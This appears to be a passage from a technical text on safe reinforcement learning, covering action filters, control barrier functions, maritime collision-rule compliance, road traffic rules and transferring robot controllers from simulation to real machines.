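Automata and robustness give the learner better feedback, but the trained policy can still choose any action. As with the wall-scraping robot, a reward can only discourage violations. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) trained simulated ships with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 50 for a collision. A 1% risk of collision lowers the average score by about one point, half from the penalty and half from the lost reward, so a shortcut that gains two points is worth the risk. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk, but never to zero. A neural network can also misjudge situations that were rare in training. Even with an extra reward for obeying the rules of the sea, about 5% of training runs ended in a collision, and this rate barely changed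 over three million steps.

An action filter checks each action before the machine carries it out. Krasowski and Althoff distinguish three kinds of filter. In the table, a robot near a wall can safely drive at up to 0.4 m/s, but its policy would otherwise drive it at 1.0 m/s.

| Kind | Treatment of unsafe actions | What the robot does | What the filter must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | a backup controller takes over | brakes to a halt | whether the backup could still keep the robot safe after the proposed action |
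| Projection | the filter changes the action as little as possible | drives at 0.4 m/s | how the safety margin responds to any action |
| Masking | the policy can choose only from safe actions | picks 0, 0.2 or 0.4 m/s | the outcome of every action on a finite list |

A safety filter has to check more than whether the next state breaks a rule, because a robot can be clear of a wall but already moving too fast to stop. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the safe region as the largest set of states from which some controller can keep the machine from ever breaking a rule. The filter has to keep the machine inside that region or a smaller one that is easier to compute.

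### A barrier function for braking

Many projection filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at speed v and can brake at up to b = 2 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition limits the robot's acceleration to b(αh/v − 1). At 2 m/s, the stopping distance is 1 m and the limits are as follows.

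| Distance to wall (m) | h (m) | Highest allowed acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a distance of 3 m, the filter changes it to −1 m/s². At 9 m, the filter does not change the same output.

The calculation depends on b. If a slippery floor limits braking to 1.5 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s and 1 m from the wall will hit it at 1 m/s, even though the filter counts that state as just safe. The engineer can prevent this by designing the filter for the worst floor, but the robot will then brake earlier on every other floor.

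Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, make the same trade-off for a small drone. The learning algorithm needs no model, but the filter needs an approximate model and a bound on the model's error. At every step, the filter plans several steps ahead and accepts an action only if, for every error within the bound, the drone can still reach a region where a known controller can keep it safe. Using a filter therefore means accounting for unknown dynamics in the error bound rather than in the policy.

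### The collision regulations as formulas

The filter in Krasowski and Althoff's study enforces traffic rules with time limits, whereas most earlier filters only kept a machine out of forbidden regions. The rules come from the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). When two ships are on a collision course, the regulations usually require one to give way by changing course and the other to "stand on", or keep its course and speed. In a head-on encounter, both must turn right.

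With the study's settings, and times in seconds, the rule for giving way to a crossing ship is

always (crossing persists → eventually[0,130] (turned right by at least 20°) and eventually[60,200] (no collision course)).

A crossing "persists" if it would last at least 60 seconds with both ships keeping their course and speed. The turn must be at least 20° so that the other crew can recognize it, and the ship must end up on a path that avoids a collision. Krasowski and Althoff chose these numbers, which are not in the regulations, and other numbers would give a different rule.

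The emergency rule has the highest priority. The three rules for giving way, which cover crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, rank equally below it. The rule for standing on ranks last, because a ship that is standing on must give way if the other ship's movements make that necessary. A ship that has started to give way under one rule finishes that manoeuvre before another of the three can apply. A six-state automaton records which rule is in force: none, standing on, one of the three for giving way, or the emergency rule.

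### From the rules to permitted actions

The filter is an action mask. When no rule applies, the policy can combine any of seven accelerations with any of seven turning rates. When the ship has to stand on, the policy can only keep course and speed.

When the ship has to give way, a program searches for suitable manoeuvres:

1. It lists the turns in the required direction that change the course by at least 20° within 40 seconds.
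2. For each turn, it predicts both ships' paths, assuming that the other ship keeps its course and speed. It adds a safety margin around the other ship based on its length.
3. A manoeuvre passes if the ships' areas never overlap and the manoeuvre ends with no collision course.
4. If it fails, the program adds another 40 seconds, either continuing the turn or going straight at the same or a higher speed. It stops when a manoeuvre passes or the total reaches 200 seconds.

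The policy then chooses among the turns that lead to a passing manoeuvre. It must follow the chosen branch for at least 40 seconds and can then choose only among continuations that also passed.

The other ship may not keep its course as assumed, so a separate check detects emergencies. It treats the other ship as a point that can accelerate at up to 0.045 m/s² in any direction and travel at up to 10 m/s, and calculates the region the ship could reach in the next 180 seconds. A ship moving at 5 m/s could be up to 81 m from its expected position after one minute and 729 m after three. The program enlarges the region to allow for the ship's size and possible headings. If the controlled ship would enter this region by keeping its course and speed, the emergency controller takes over.

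The emergency controller has three modes. Normally, it steers behind the other ship's stern. If the other ship is approaching almost head-on, doing so would increase the danger, so the controller turns 90° instead. If the other ship is far behind and accelerating briefly would certainly resolve the danger, the controller speeds up. The controller can steer and accelerate harder than the policy. The emergency ends when the other ship is behind, moving away and more than 350 m distant.

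### Results on constructed and recorded encounters

Dangerous encounters are rare in shipping records, so Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 of them, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. The controlled ship was a simulated container vessel 175 m long. They trained three kinds of policy: one with an ordinary reward, one with an additional reward for following the rules, and one with both the additional reward and the filter. They trained each kind with ten random seeds, for three million steps per seed. They also tested the policies trained without the filter a second time with the filter on.

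Another 49 encounters came from ship traffic recorded off the US coast in January 2019. In each, the simulation replaced one of the two recorded ships with the controlled ship.

| Training | Filter in test | Goals, constructed (%) | Collisions, constructed (%) | Goals, recorded (%) | Collisions, recorded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | no | 86.8 | 3.13 | 83.1 | 0.41 |
| Rule-based reward | no | 90.7 | 2.85 | 84.7 | 0.41 |
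| Ordinary reward | yes | 44.0 | 0 | 78.3 | 0 |
| Rule-based reward | yes | 47.6 | 0 | 82.4 | 0 |
| Rule-based reward and filter | yes | 86.3 | 0 | 78.2 | 0 |

None of the runs with the filter broke a rule. Without it, the policies trained on the rule-based reward averaged 2.24 violations per constructed encounter. Each 10-second step on which a ship failed to stand on (keep its course and speed) counts as a violation, so a single lapse can add several.

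The collision results are much stronger for the constructed encounters than for the recorded ones. If each of the ten policies faced every recorded encounter once, the 0.41% collision rate means two collisions in 490 runs, and the difference between two and zero could easily be due to chance.

The most useful result for an engineer is the drop from 90.7% to 47.6% when the filter was added only after training. Krasowski and Althoff think the likely cause is that the filter puts the policy in situations that were rare in training. A policy trained without the filter learns to head for its destination and is rarely forced into a long turn. After such a turn, the ship may be well off its usual route and pointing the wrong way. Policies trained without the filter also needed the emergency controller in about 10% of time steps, compared with 6% for those trained with it.

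*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same effect in robots that learn from demonstrations. Each correction changes the next state, so the robot gradually moves away from the states in its training data. Its proposed remedy is to demonstrate more varied ways of completing the task.

On recorded traffic, adding the filter only after training reduced goals reached by just 2.3 percentage points with the rule-based reward and 4.8 with the ordinary one. These encounters were less dangerous, and the unfiltered policies collided less and broke fewer rules in them. The emergency controller was active in only 2% to 3% of time steps. With fewer corrections, the ships mostly stayed in situations familiar from training. The three filtered groups did not differ significantly in goals reached, so training with the filter brought no measurable benefit here. Training with the filter therefore matters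 most where the filter will intervene often.

### What "provable" covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that the permitted actions comply with their formulas. They assume open sea, exactly two motorized ships, and a starting position in which no rule applies yet. They also assume that the controlled ship moves exactly as its model predicts and that the other ship's position, heading and speed are measured without error. The emergency check needs correct bounds on the other ship's speed and acceleration.

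Several of these assumptions would fail at sea. The ship model leaves out wind, waves and current, and real position measurements have errors. With three ships, the rules can conflict, since a ship may have to stand on for one neighbour and give way to another. COLREGS doesn't resolve this conflict, so Krasowski and Althoff say nobody can verify compliance until regulators extend the rules.

Even under the assumptions, the proof doesn't rule out collisions. The regulations require a last-minute manoeuvre that minimizes the risk but don't define what that means, so Krasowski and Althoff could not specify or verify it. Their formula requires an "emergency manoeuvre", and whatever the emergency controller does counts as one, so the controller satisfies this rule by definition. No collisions occurred in the tests, but in the constructed ones the other ship kept a nearly constant course and speed,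 which does little to test a controller meant to handle ships that behave unpredictably.

There is also no proof that the search always finds a compliant manoeuvre. The time limits and thresholds have to be tuned so that a ship detects an encounter early enough to respond, and proving that a given set of values always works is left for future work. Other filters have a fallback for when no safe action remains. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one for cars that switches to adaptive cruise control.

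The word "provable" is therefore justified for the formulas about giving way and standing on, as long as the assumptions hold and the search succeeds, but a real ship with this filter could still collide.

### Later work on ships

Members of the same group later tried to improve compliance without a filter. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) use a program to search for encounters in which the current policy breaks a rule while the other ship obeys the rules that apply to it. They then train the policy on these encounters.

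They tested the policies in 10,000 random encounters. In those where a rule for giving way applied, compliance rose from 78.3% with ordinary training to about 90% with harder training, but the share of destinations reached fell from 75.1% to about 45%. If encounters in which no rule applied also count as compliant, both kinds of policy score above 95%, which hides most of the improvement. On encounters generated to cause violations, compliance doubled from 36% to about 72%. Harder training therefore improved compliance considerably but left it far from guaranteed. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of the 2024 study because the simulator and task differ.

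Other researchers have relaxed the guarantee to save computation. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) detects which rule applies and sets waypoints for a path that will probably comply with it. This method doesn't need a model of how the other ships move.

*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) extends filters based on barrier functions to groups of uncrewed vessels. It reports that these filters can eliminate collisions in situations that COLREGS doesn't cover. The vessels resolved encounters more efficiently when they also followed a behaviour based on COLREGS, so a filter that only prevents collisions doesn't fully replace traffic rules.

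*Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) uses a barrier-function filter on real vessels. A vessel can't observe another vessel's steering commands or measure how quickly the other responds to them. So the filter uses a very simple motion model and assumes the other vessel turns hard towards the first at full speed.

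### Traffic rules on the road

German road law requires drivers to leave enough distance to stop safely even if the car ahead brakes suddenly. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, express this rule in STL. Whenever another car is ahead in the same lane, the driver must keep a safe distance, except for a short period after that car cuts in.

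The safe distance depends on both cars' speeds. A car at 29 m/s following one at 20 m/s needs a gap of about 42 m if both can brake at 8 m/s² and the following car takes half a second to react. The simulated highway filter in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces a fixed 20 m gap for cars travelling at 20 to 29 m/s. A fixed distance is simpler to enforce, but it isn't the legal rule. The filter also blocks a lane change when another car is alongside, and a decision tree shows the driver or engineer why an action was unavailable.

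*SanDRA* (2025) applies the formalized German rules to a language model that chooses driving actions. It combines each proposed action with the rules in a single formula and checks the formula by calculating which positions the car can reach. This avoids leaving the interpretation of the rules to the model, as putting them in its prompt would. A filter can thus check actions from any source, not only from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) uses a standard tool to generate the filter from temporal-logic rules, but demonstrates it only in a simple simulation.

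Huang and colleagues show why such checks have to look far enough ahead, using the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner with a two-second horizon detects no violation until the car is close to the sign, and by then the car can't get back into the right lane. The researchers trained a network to estimate future compliance from each position and included its estimates in the planner's objective. On recorded motorway traffic with added signs, the estimate began to fall about 70 m before the sign, compared with 50 m for the planner's own rule check.

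The planner can still break a rule and take the penalty, so this method isn't a filter. Huang and colleagues rank safe distance above the overtaking ban, and the ban above a rule against driving faster than traffic on the left. But they trained on each rule separately, and they report only learning curves and maps of the estimates, not violation rates.

### Deadlines and recharging

Yüksel and colleagues handle deadlines with a barrier function that measures spare time instead of distance. Spare time is the time left before the deadline minus the longest time the trip could take.

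Suppose a robot can drive at 1 m/s, disturbances can slow it by up to 0.1 m/s, and its charger is on a vehicle that can move at up to 0.2 m/s. The charger is 18 m away, and the robot has 60 seconds to reach it. In the worst case, the charger moves another 12 m away in that time, so the robot must cover 30 m at 0.9 m/s, which takes 33 seconds. That leaves 27 seconds to spare, so the policy can do other work. If the robot is still 18 m away with 30 seconds left, the trip could take 27 seconds, so the filter will soon steer it towards the charger.

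When there are several tasks, the program finds an order in which the robot can meet every deadline and applies the barrier with the least spare time. The policy earns its reward for monitoring a region rather than for meeting deadlines, which the filter enforces throughout training.

In one simulated test, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps. It met this requirement 99.56% of the time during learning. The rate was 95.2% in a harder test, where the robot also had to visit two randomly moving targets during set periods and stay at each for 10 steps. The robot earned a lower reward than one with no deadlines, because trips to chargers and targets took time away from monitoring.

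Most failures were late arrivals. When the robot's speed limit makes it impossible to satisfy the barrier condition, the filter relaxes the condition as little as possible. Yüksel and colleagues prove an upper bound on the delay, but the bound grows with the amount of relaxation, which the proof doesn't cap. A late arrival still breaks the formula, and it would strand a robot with no battery reserve. The method as tested also assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, so a car or a ship would need a different calculation of travel time.

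### Recovery when the dynamics are unknown

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) build a replacement filter that can work with different amounts of knowledge. They train a task policy to earn rewards and a backup policy to avoid violations. Before each action, the filter estimates the probability of a violation if the machine takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is too high, the filter uses the backup policy's action instead. An automaton tracks rules that depend on history.

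The user chooses the total acceptable risk, and the filter divides it among the steps. An acceptable risk of 5% over 100 steps, for example, allows 0.05% per step. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the filter obtains its estimates:

- If it knows all the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training.
- If it estimates the probabilities from data, the guarantee holds with high probability once the learner has tried every action in every state often enough.
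- If it learns the risk directly, without a model, the proof covers only what happens in the limit of endless training.

For a room of 144 grid cells with four possible actions, a 20-step prediction and a 1% risk threshold, the formula requires billions of visits to each combination of cell and action, ignoring a constant factor. The learner also has to try the dangerous actions before the filter can reliably block them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a ship.

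In tests on grid worlds, video games and simulated robots, the filter usually kept violations within the chosen limit. In one game, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. For large problems like this one, a neural network predicts the outcomes, and the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy.

*SAFTER* (2026) also judges actions by whether a backup controller could still recover, and includes tests on a real robot. In simulation, its policies still performed well with the filter switched off, which suggests they had learned to avoid most actions that would have triggered it.

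### Are filters too cautious?

Filters are often criticized for making machines overly cautious and interfering with learning. In the constructed ship encounters, the filtered policies reached their destinations 4.4 percentage points less often than the policies with the rule-based reward. Some of those unfiltered ships broke rules on the way, however, so part of the gap comes from obeying the rules. The difference between the filtered policies and those trained on the ordinary reward was only half a percentage point.

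Oh and colleagues prove that if the same ideal filter is active in training and in use, the best policy the learner can find gets as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. An ideal filter blocks an action only if the action could take the machine out of the largest safe region. No perfectly safe policy could use such an action, so blocking it does not exclude any of those policies. In simulated benchmark tasks, they saw no violations during training, and the final policies did at least as well as unfiltered ones.

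The theorem compares filtered policies only with other safe policies, so an unsafe policy may still get more reward. It also requires the ideal filter, which is rarely available when the dynamics are uncertain. The braking filter above isn't ideal even with perfect knowledge of the brakes. At 5 m from the wall and 2 m/s, it forbids any acceleration, although the robot could speed up to 3 m/s over the next half second and still stop with 1.5 m to spare. A larger α would permit this but would require harder braking later.

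A filter's drawbacks also depend on how engineers use it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe "chattering", in which a policy repeatedly moves toward a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it, so the machine moves jerkily. They made three changes to training: the filter corrected the policy's actions, the reward penalized each correction according to its size, and every episode started from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. In simulation and on a real Crazyflie drone, these changes improved final performance and reduced chattering. The policy also needed less training data because it spent no time on crashes.

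A policy trained this way may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it, which matters little if the filter is always on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy then learns tactics that avoid needless corrections.

The evidence suggests that filters reduce performance mainly when engineers add them after training or assume very wide bounds on the disturbance. Training with the filter largely solves the first problem. Narrowing the bounds requires better knowledge of the machine, which engineers can get by measuring the disturbance on the hardware.

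## Moving a controller from simulation to the machine

Most of the policies described so far were trained in a simulator, and many were never run on a real machine. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behavior in the simulator and its behavior on the real machine. With an ordinary reward, a small change in the trajectory usually changes the return only slightly. A formula is either true or false, so the same change may have no effect or may turn every success into a failure.

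### Where the simulator and the machine differ

| Source of error | Typical simulator | Real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, friction, inertia | one fixed value each | hard to measure, and they change over time |
| Contact | rigid bodies that touch at points or through springs | surfaces deform, stick and slip |
| Motors and battery | full torque at once | lag, play in the joints, less torque when the voltage drops |
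| Sensors | exact readings | noise, bias, missing readings on shiny or transparent surfaces |
| Delay | actions take effect immediately | time passes between reading, decision and movement |
| State estimation | the policy gets the true position | software estimates the position from sensor data |
| Success test | a rule applied to the simulator's state | the physical outcome that the rule stands for |

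Aljalbout and colleagues describe the physical causes listed in the first three rows. They add that small errors in a simulator's step-by-step calculation can build up over a long task, which matters for formulas with long time windows. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) covers the sensing and delay problems.

The last row concerns the formula itself. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a success rule that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Making the simulator's physics more accurate can't fix such a rule. Each kind of gap needs its own remedy. Varying the floor's friction in training, for example, won't help a robot whose camera images arrive late. The book therefore advises engineers to identify the gap before changing anything.

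Evaluating a formula is also harder on hardware than in simulation. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool that evaluates robot policies against STL formulas, works in simulation, with exactly one observation per action. Real sensors report at different times and with different delays, so whether a run is judged to meet a tight deadline can depend on how the engineer aligns the recordings in time.

### How a small error changes the verdict

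Suppose a wheeled robot is driving at 1 m/s towards a wall 2 m away. It must never come closer than 0.20 m, and it must get within 0.30 m in 1.8 seconds:

always (distance ≥ 0.20) and eventually[0,1.8] (distance ≤ 0.30).

In the simulator, the policy learned to start braking 0.50 m from the wall. With full braking of 2 m/s², the robot stops 0.25 m from the wall. The table shows how the same policy performs on slightly different machines.

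| Machine | Stops at (m) | Within 0.30 m after (s) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 0.250 | 1.78 | true |
| Brakes respond 40 milliseconds late | 0.210 | 1.74 | true |
| Brakes 10% weaker | 0.222 | 1.76 | true |
| Both brake errors | 0.182 | 1.73 | **false** |
| Robot 3% slower | 0.265 | 1.84 | **false** |

The robot still satisfies the formula with either brake error alone, but not with both. The slower robot stays farther from the wall than in simulation but misses the deadline by about 0.04 seconds. An engineer therefore can't assume a single worst-case value for every parameter, because a lower speed makes it easier to stay clear of the wall but harder to meet the deadline.

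### Measuring the machine

The most direct way to reduce the mismatch between simulator and machine is to make the simulator more accurate. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small F1TENTH racing car. An expert drove the car for 36 minutes while a motion-capture system and onboard sensors recorded its movement 100 times a second. The team then adjusted the simulator's parameters until simulated trajectories stayed close to the recorded ones over stretches of 85 readings, which penalized small errors that add up over time.

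The simulator included lag in the steering and drive motors, with the wheels turning towards the commanded angle at a rate proportional to the remaining difference. When the team removed this lag and retrained, the new policy steered too late on the real car and averaged 6.79 seconds per lap, compared with 5.77 for the policy trained with lag. The task had no temporal-logic formula, but if one had set a 6.3-second deadline for each lap, leaving out motor lag would have made the policy miss it on a typical lap instead of meeting it.

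One policy commanded the wheel speed, and another commanded how fast the wheel speed changes. They earned similar rewards in simulation, but on the real car the first often left the track by more than 20 cm and couldn't complete 10 laps without crashing. Limiting sudden changes in the commands made the policy much easier to transfer.

Measurement requires instruments, data from the whole range of movements the policy will use, and a model that includes the relevant mechanisms. It fails if the machine later changes. The racing results also leave out state-estimation errors, because motion capture supplied the car's position during the tests.

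### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization means varying the simulator's physical parameters during training, so that the policy learns to tolerate errors in them. At the start of each episode, Czechmanowski and colleagues multiplied parameters by a new random factor with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%. They tested each setting for 20 laps.

With more variation in friction, the policies tended to drive more slowly and stray off the track less. Varying every parameter, including mass and weight distribution, made the policies slower and less accurate than varying friction alone did. The policy had no memory of earlier readings, so it couldn't identify the car's parameters and had to drive in one cautious style for all of them. The team settled on varying only friction, by 2%.

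Overly cautious policies are a particular problem when the formula has deadlines, because a policy that slows down to stay safe may arrive late. Training also maximizes the average return over the simulated machines, so the policy may still violate the formula on some of them. Da and colleagues note that heavy randomization can also destabilize training. Some methods avoid this by starting with little variation and adding more as the policy improves.

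Randomization also can't add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. If the simulated brakes always respond instantly, varying the mass and friction won't reproduce a 40-millisecond delay.

### Tightening the formula

Another response is to train on a stricter formula than the machine has to satisfy. If real and simulated distances never differ by more than 5 cm, a robot that stays at least 25 cm from the wall in simulation will stay at least 20 cm from it in reality. For a whole formula, the engineer can require a robustness of at least 5 cm in simulation.

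The engineer has to know how far the whole real trajectory can drift from the simulated one, which is harder than knowing a sensor's error. A small early difference changes the policy's later actions, which can shrink or enlarge that difference. *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic* (2022) warns that the margin of one run is weak evidence of whether the formula will hold in other runs with disturbances.

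Tightening can also make the task impossible. In the wall example, the two brake errors together moved the stopping point by almost 7 cm, so the engineer might raise the limit in training from 0.20 to 0.27 m. The robot would then have to start braking at 0.52 m. Even in a perfect simulation, it would take 1.81 seconds to get within 0.30 m and miss the 1.8-second deadline. Since the robot is using its full speed and full braking, no policy can do better. The engineer must relax the deadline, improve the brakes or find a smaller bound on the errors.

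A controller that must meet deadlines needs a margin in time as well as distance. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) distinguishes space robustness, the usual kind, from time robustness, which measures how far a signal can shift earlier or later before the formula becomes false. Masking affects both. The simulated robot has about 0.02 seconds to spare, so arriving 0.04 seconds later than planned violates the formula.

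*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) calculates how large a disturbance an existing controller tolerates under four basic LTL requirements: always staying in a region, eventually reaching it, eventually staying there for good, and returning to it infinitely often. The bounds are less conservative than generic ones because they use the sets of states that the design program built when it made the controller. A trained neural network has no such sets, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

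### Learning the model's error from data

A single bound on the gap between the simulation and the machine has to cover the worst case. A robot might follow its model closely on a straight path but drift several centimetres from it in a fast turn. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, therefore learn a bound that depends on the state and the action.

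The team started from the failure of an earlier method, which had learned such a bound by assuming that the same action in the same state always has the same result. They ran a controller designed with that method 1,000 times from one starting position in Gazebo, a simulator with random sensor and motor errors. The simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, collided in 44 runs.

The new method runs the detailed simulator many times for each sampled state and action, averages the results, and compares the average with the simple model's prediction. It then fits a function that lies above all the measured differences and adds allowances for averaging errors and for the states between samples. The controller treats the difference between the simulator and the simple model as a disturbance that stays within this bound.

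The confidence depends on the number of repetitions. If the random error has a standard deviation of 1 cm and the engineer adds two allowances of 0.5 cm, 400 repetitions give at least 97% confidence for one coordinate. This figure applies to each state and action separately, so the confidence that all the bounds hold together could be lower. Each bound applies to the average next state, and individual outcomes scatter around that average.

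Repeating an action 400 times from an identical state is easy in a simulator but very hard on a robot. The study uses simulators in place of real systems throughout, Gazebo for the TurtleBot and PyBullet for a pendulum, so the method has not yet been used to measure the gap between simulation and a physical machine.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures how far the machine departs from the simulator, adds that much uncertainty to the simulator, and tests the controller there. The controllers that passed then succeeded on physical robots, including small ones in the Robotarium, a shared robotics laboratory, and a four-legged one. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found that the measured gap differed between environments, so a gap measured in one environment may not apply in another.

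### Cai and Vasile's learned model and filter

*Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021; journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, 2025) combines an LTL task with an action filter that uses a learned error bound while the policy is still training. An automaton tracks the task, and each automaton state has its own pair of neural networks.

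The method models the machine's dynamics as a known part plus an unknown part d(s) that depends on the state s. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating functions, uses recorded movements to produce a best estimate of d(s) and a standard deviation, which is small near the recorded data and large elsewhere. The filter assumes that the true d(s) lies within k standard deviations of the estimate.

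Suppose a slope is estimated to reduce a rover's braking by 0.3 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². Allowing k = 2 standard deviations either way, the true reduction should be between 0.1 and 0.5 m/s². The filter changes the policy's action only as much as needed to satisfy a barrier-function condition that accounts for this uncertainty. On unfamiliar ground, the range is wider and the filter intervenes earlier.

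#### What the confidence bound guarantees

According to Cai and Vasile, if the band for each of n state components is correct with probability 1 − δ, all n bands are correct with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. A cart carrying a pole has four state components, so this lower bound is about 96% for δ = 1% and 81% for δ = 5%. If the machine starts in the safe region and every action meets the barrier condition, it stays in that region with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ.

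The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The unknown part must be smooth enough for the chosen Gaussian process to represent. It must also be a fixed function of the state, which fits a constant slope better than a gust of wind.
- The band has to contain the true value everywhere the machine goes. A band with a separate 99% chance of being right at each of 200 steps would be right at all of them only 13% of the time, if the errors were independent.
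- An engineer must supply a valid safe region, meaning one in which the motors can actually keep the machine.
- The filter must always find an action that meets the barrier condition.

When no such action exists, the filter relaxes the condition. The method penalizes this relaxation heavily but doesn't cap it. The guarantee is then only approximate and covers only a larger region. If the barrier measures distance in metres, a relaxation of 0.02 could, with one plausible setting, allow the machine to go 0.2 m past its limit.

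#### Experiments

All the experiments were simulations in which the filter's model had deliberately wrong parameters. The errors were 30% for a cart with a pole, 40% for a pendulum and 25% for a car-like robot, which also had random noise in its acceleration. The cart had to visit two zones repeatedly without leaving its track or dropping the pole. The car-like robot represented a Mars rover that had to visit ten places around the Victoria crater in order, return to the start and repeat the tour, while staying out of the crater.

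Cai and Vasile describe the success rates as near perfect but give success and safety rates only in charts. When the filter corrected an action, the learner received a penalty proportional to the correction, and the automaton moved to its failure state. Without this step, policies stayed close to the edge of the safe region and the cart's safety rate was lower, so the filter alone didn't prevent every violation. For the endless Mars tour, the filter and the added penalties raised training time from 22.7 to 40.4 hours.

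The experiments also test a case that the theorem doesn't cover. The proof assumes that the engineer knows exactly how strongly an action moves the machine. In the car-like robot, one of the wrong parameters was the factor that converts the command into acceleration, so the model's error depended on the action as well as the state. The good results suggest that the method tolerates such errors, but the stated probability doesn't strictly apply when they are present. Cai and Vasile leave the gap between simulation and real machines to future work.

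### Learning on the machine under supervision

A reliable filter makes it possible to train on the machine itself. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained a real F1TENTH car from scratch this way in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*. The only requirement was that the car stay on the track.

Before training, a program divided the track map into 2.5 cm cells and the car's heading into 41 segments. It deleted every combination of cell and heading from which all steering commands led off the track or into a deleted combination, and repeated this until there were no more to delete. During training, a supervisor predicted the result of each action. If the action would take the car out of the remaining safe combinations, a simple controller steered it back towards the centreline. The policy's only reward was a penalty of 1 for each intervention.

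The car drove two laps at 2 m/s, stopping regularly to update its policy. Training took about 800 steps and 10 minutes, and the car did not crash. The team then removed the supervisor and compared the policy with one trained for 30,000 steps in simulation. On the real training track, the policy trained on the car took 32.5 seconds per lap and the one trained in simulation took 35.5 seconds. On a second track, the times were 10.1 and 12.8 seconds.

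Learning on the real car may explain only part of this advantage, because the other policy had a different reward and no supervisor. In a comparison done entirely in simulation, training with the supervisor also produced faster laps and, on one track, raised the completion rate from 70% to 95%. The supervisor needs a map and a model of the car. This model ignores skidding, so the safe set would be unreliable at racing speeds.

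Some machines can learn from failed attempts without being damaged. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a robot arm that had to push a puck to a goal. They expected no setting of the simulator's parameters to match reality. A policy trained for the task in simulation failed in all six real trials.

The team then used the simulator to train a set of policies that explore, for example by pushing the puck in different ways. They ran these on the real arm and trained the final policy on the resulting data. This approach succeeded in all six trials. Touching the puck requires less precision than pushing it to an exact place, so exploration can transfer to the real arm even when the finished skill doesn't. The robot still has to fail while it explores, which rules out this approach for tasks where failure is dangerous.

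### Drones trained by differentiating a formula

In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a Crazyflie drone and a Panda robot arm directly on STL formulas. They then tested the drone in real flights and reported comparable results from simulation for one task.

One formula concerns a random cue. A signal visible for one second tells the drone to go to region A or region B. The drone must stay out of the chosen region for the next second, then enter it and remain there for half a second, finishing within five seconds of the start. For region A, the formula is

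always[1,2] (not in A) and eventually[2,4.5] always[0,0.5] (in A),

and the drone must also stay inside its flight area throughout.

#### A population of 64 policies

The method trains 64 policies at once, repeating four steps:

1. Each policy controls a number of simulated episodes.
2. A program scores each whole trajectory by its robustness, using log-sum-exp in place of the minimum and maximum. It then differentiates the score through the simulator to find how a small change in each action would improve the result.
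3. The program converts these changes into adjustments to the policy's neural network.
4. Policies that choose similar actions share their adjustments, while an added term pushes them apart so that they don't all learn the same behaviour.

A failed flight is still useful for training because its score shows which changes would bring it closer to success. This calculation is approximate, since it ignores how an action alters later observations. At the end, the team selects one policy using separate test cases.

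#### Simulated benchmarks

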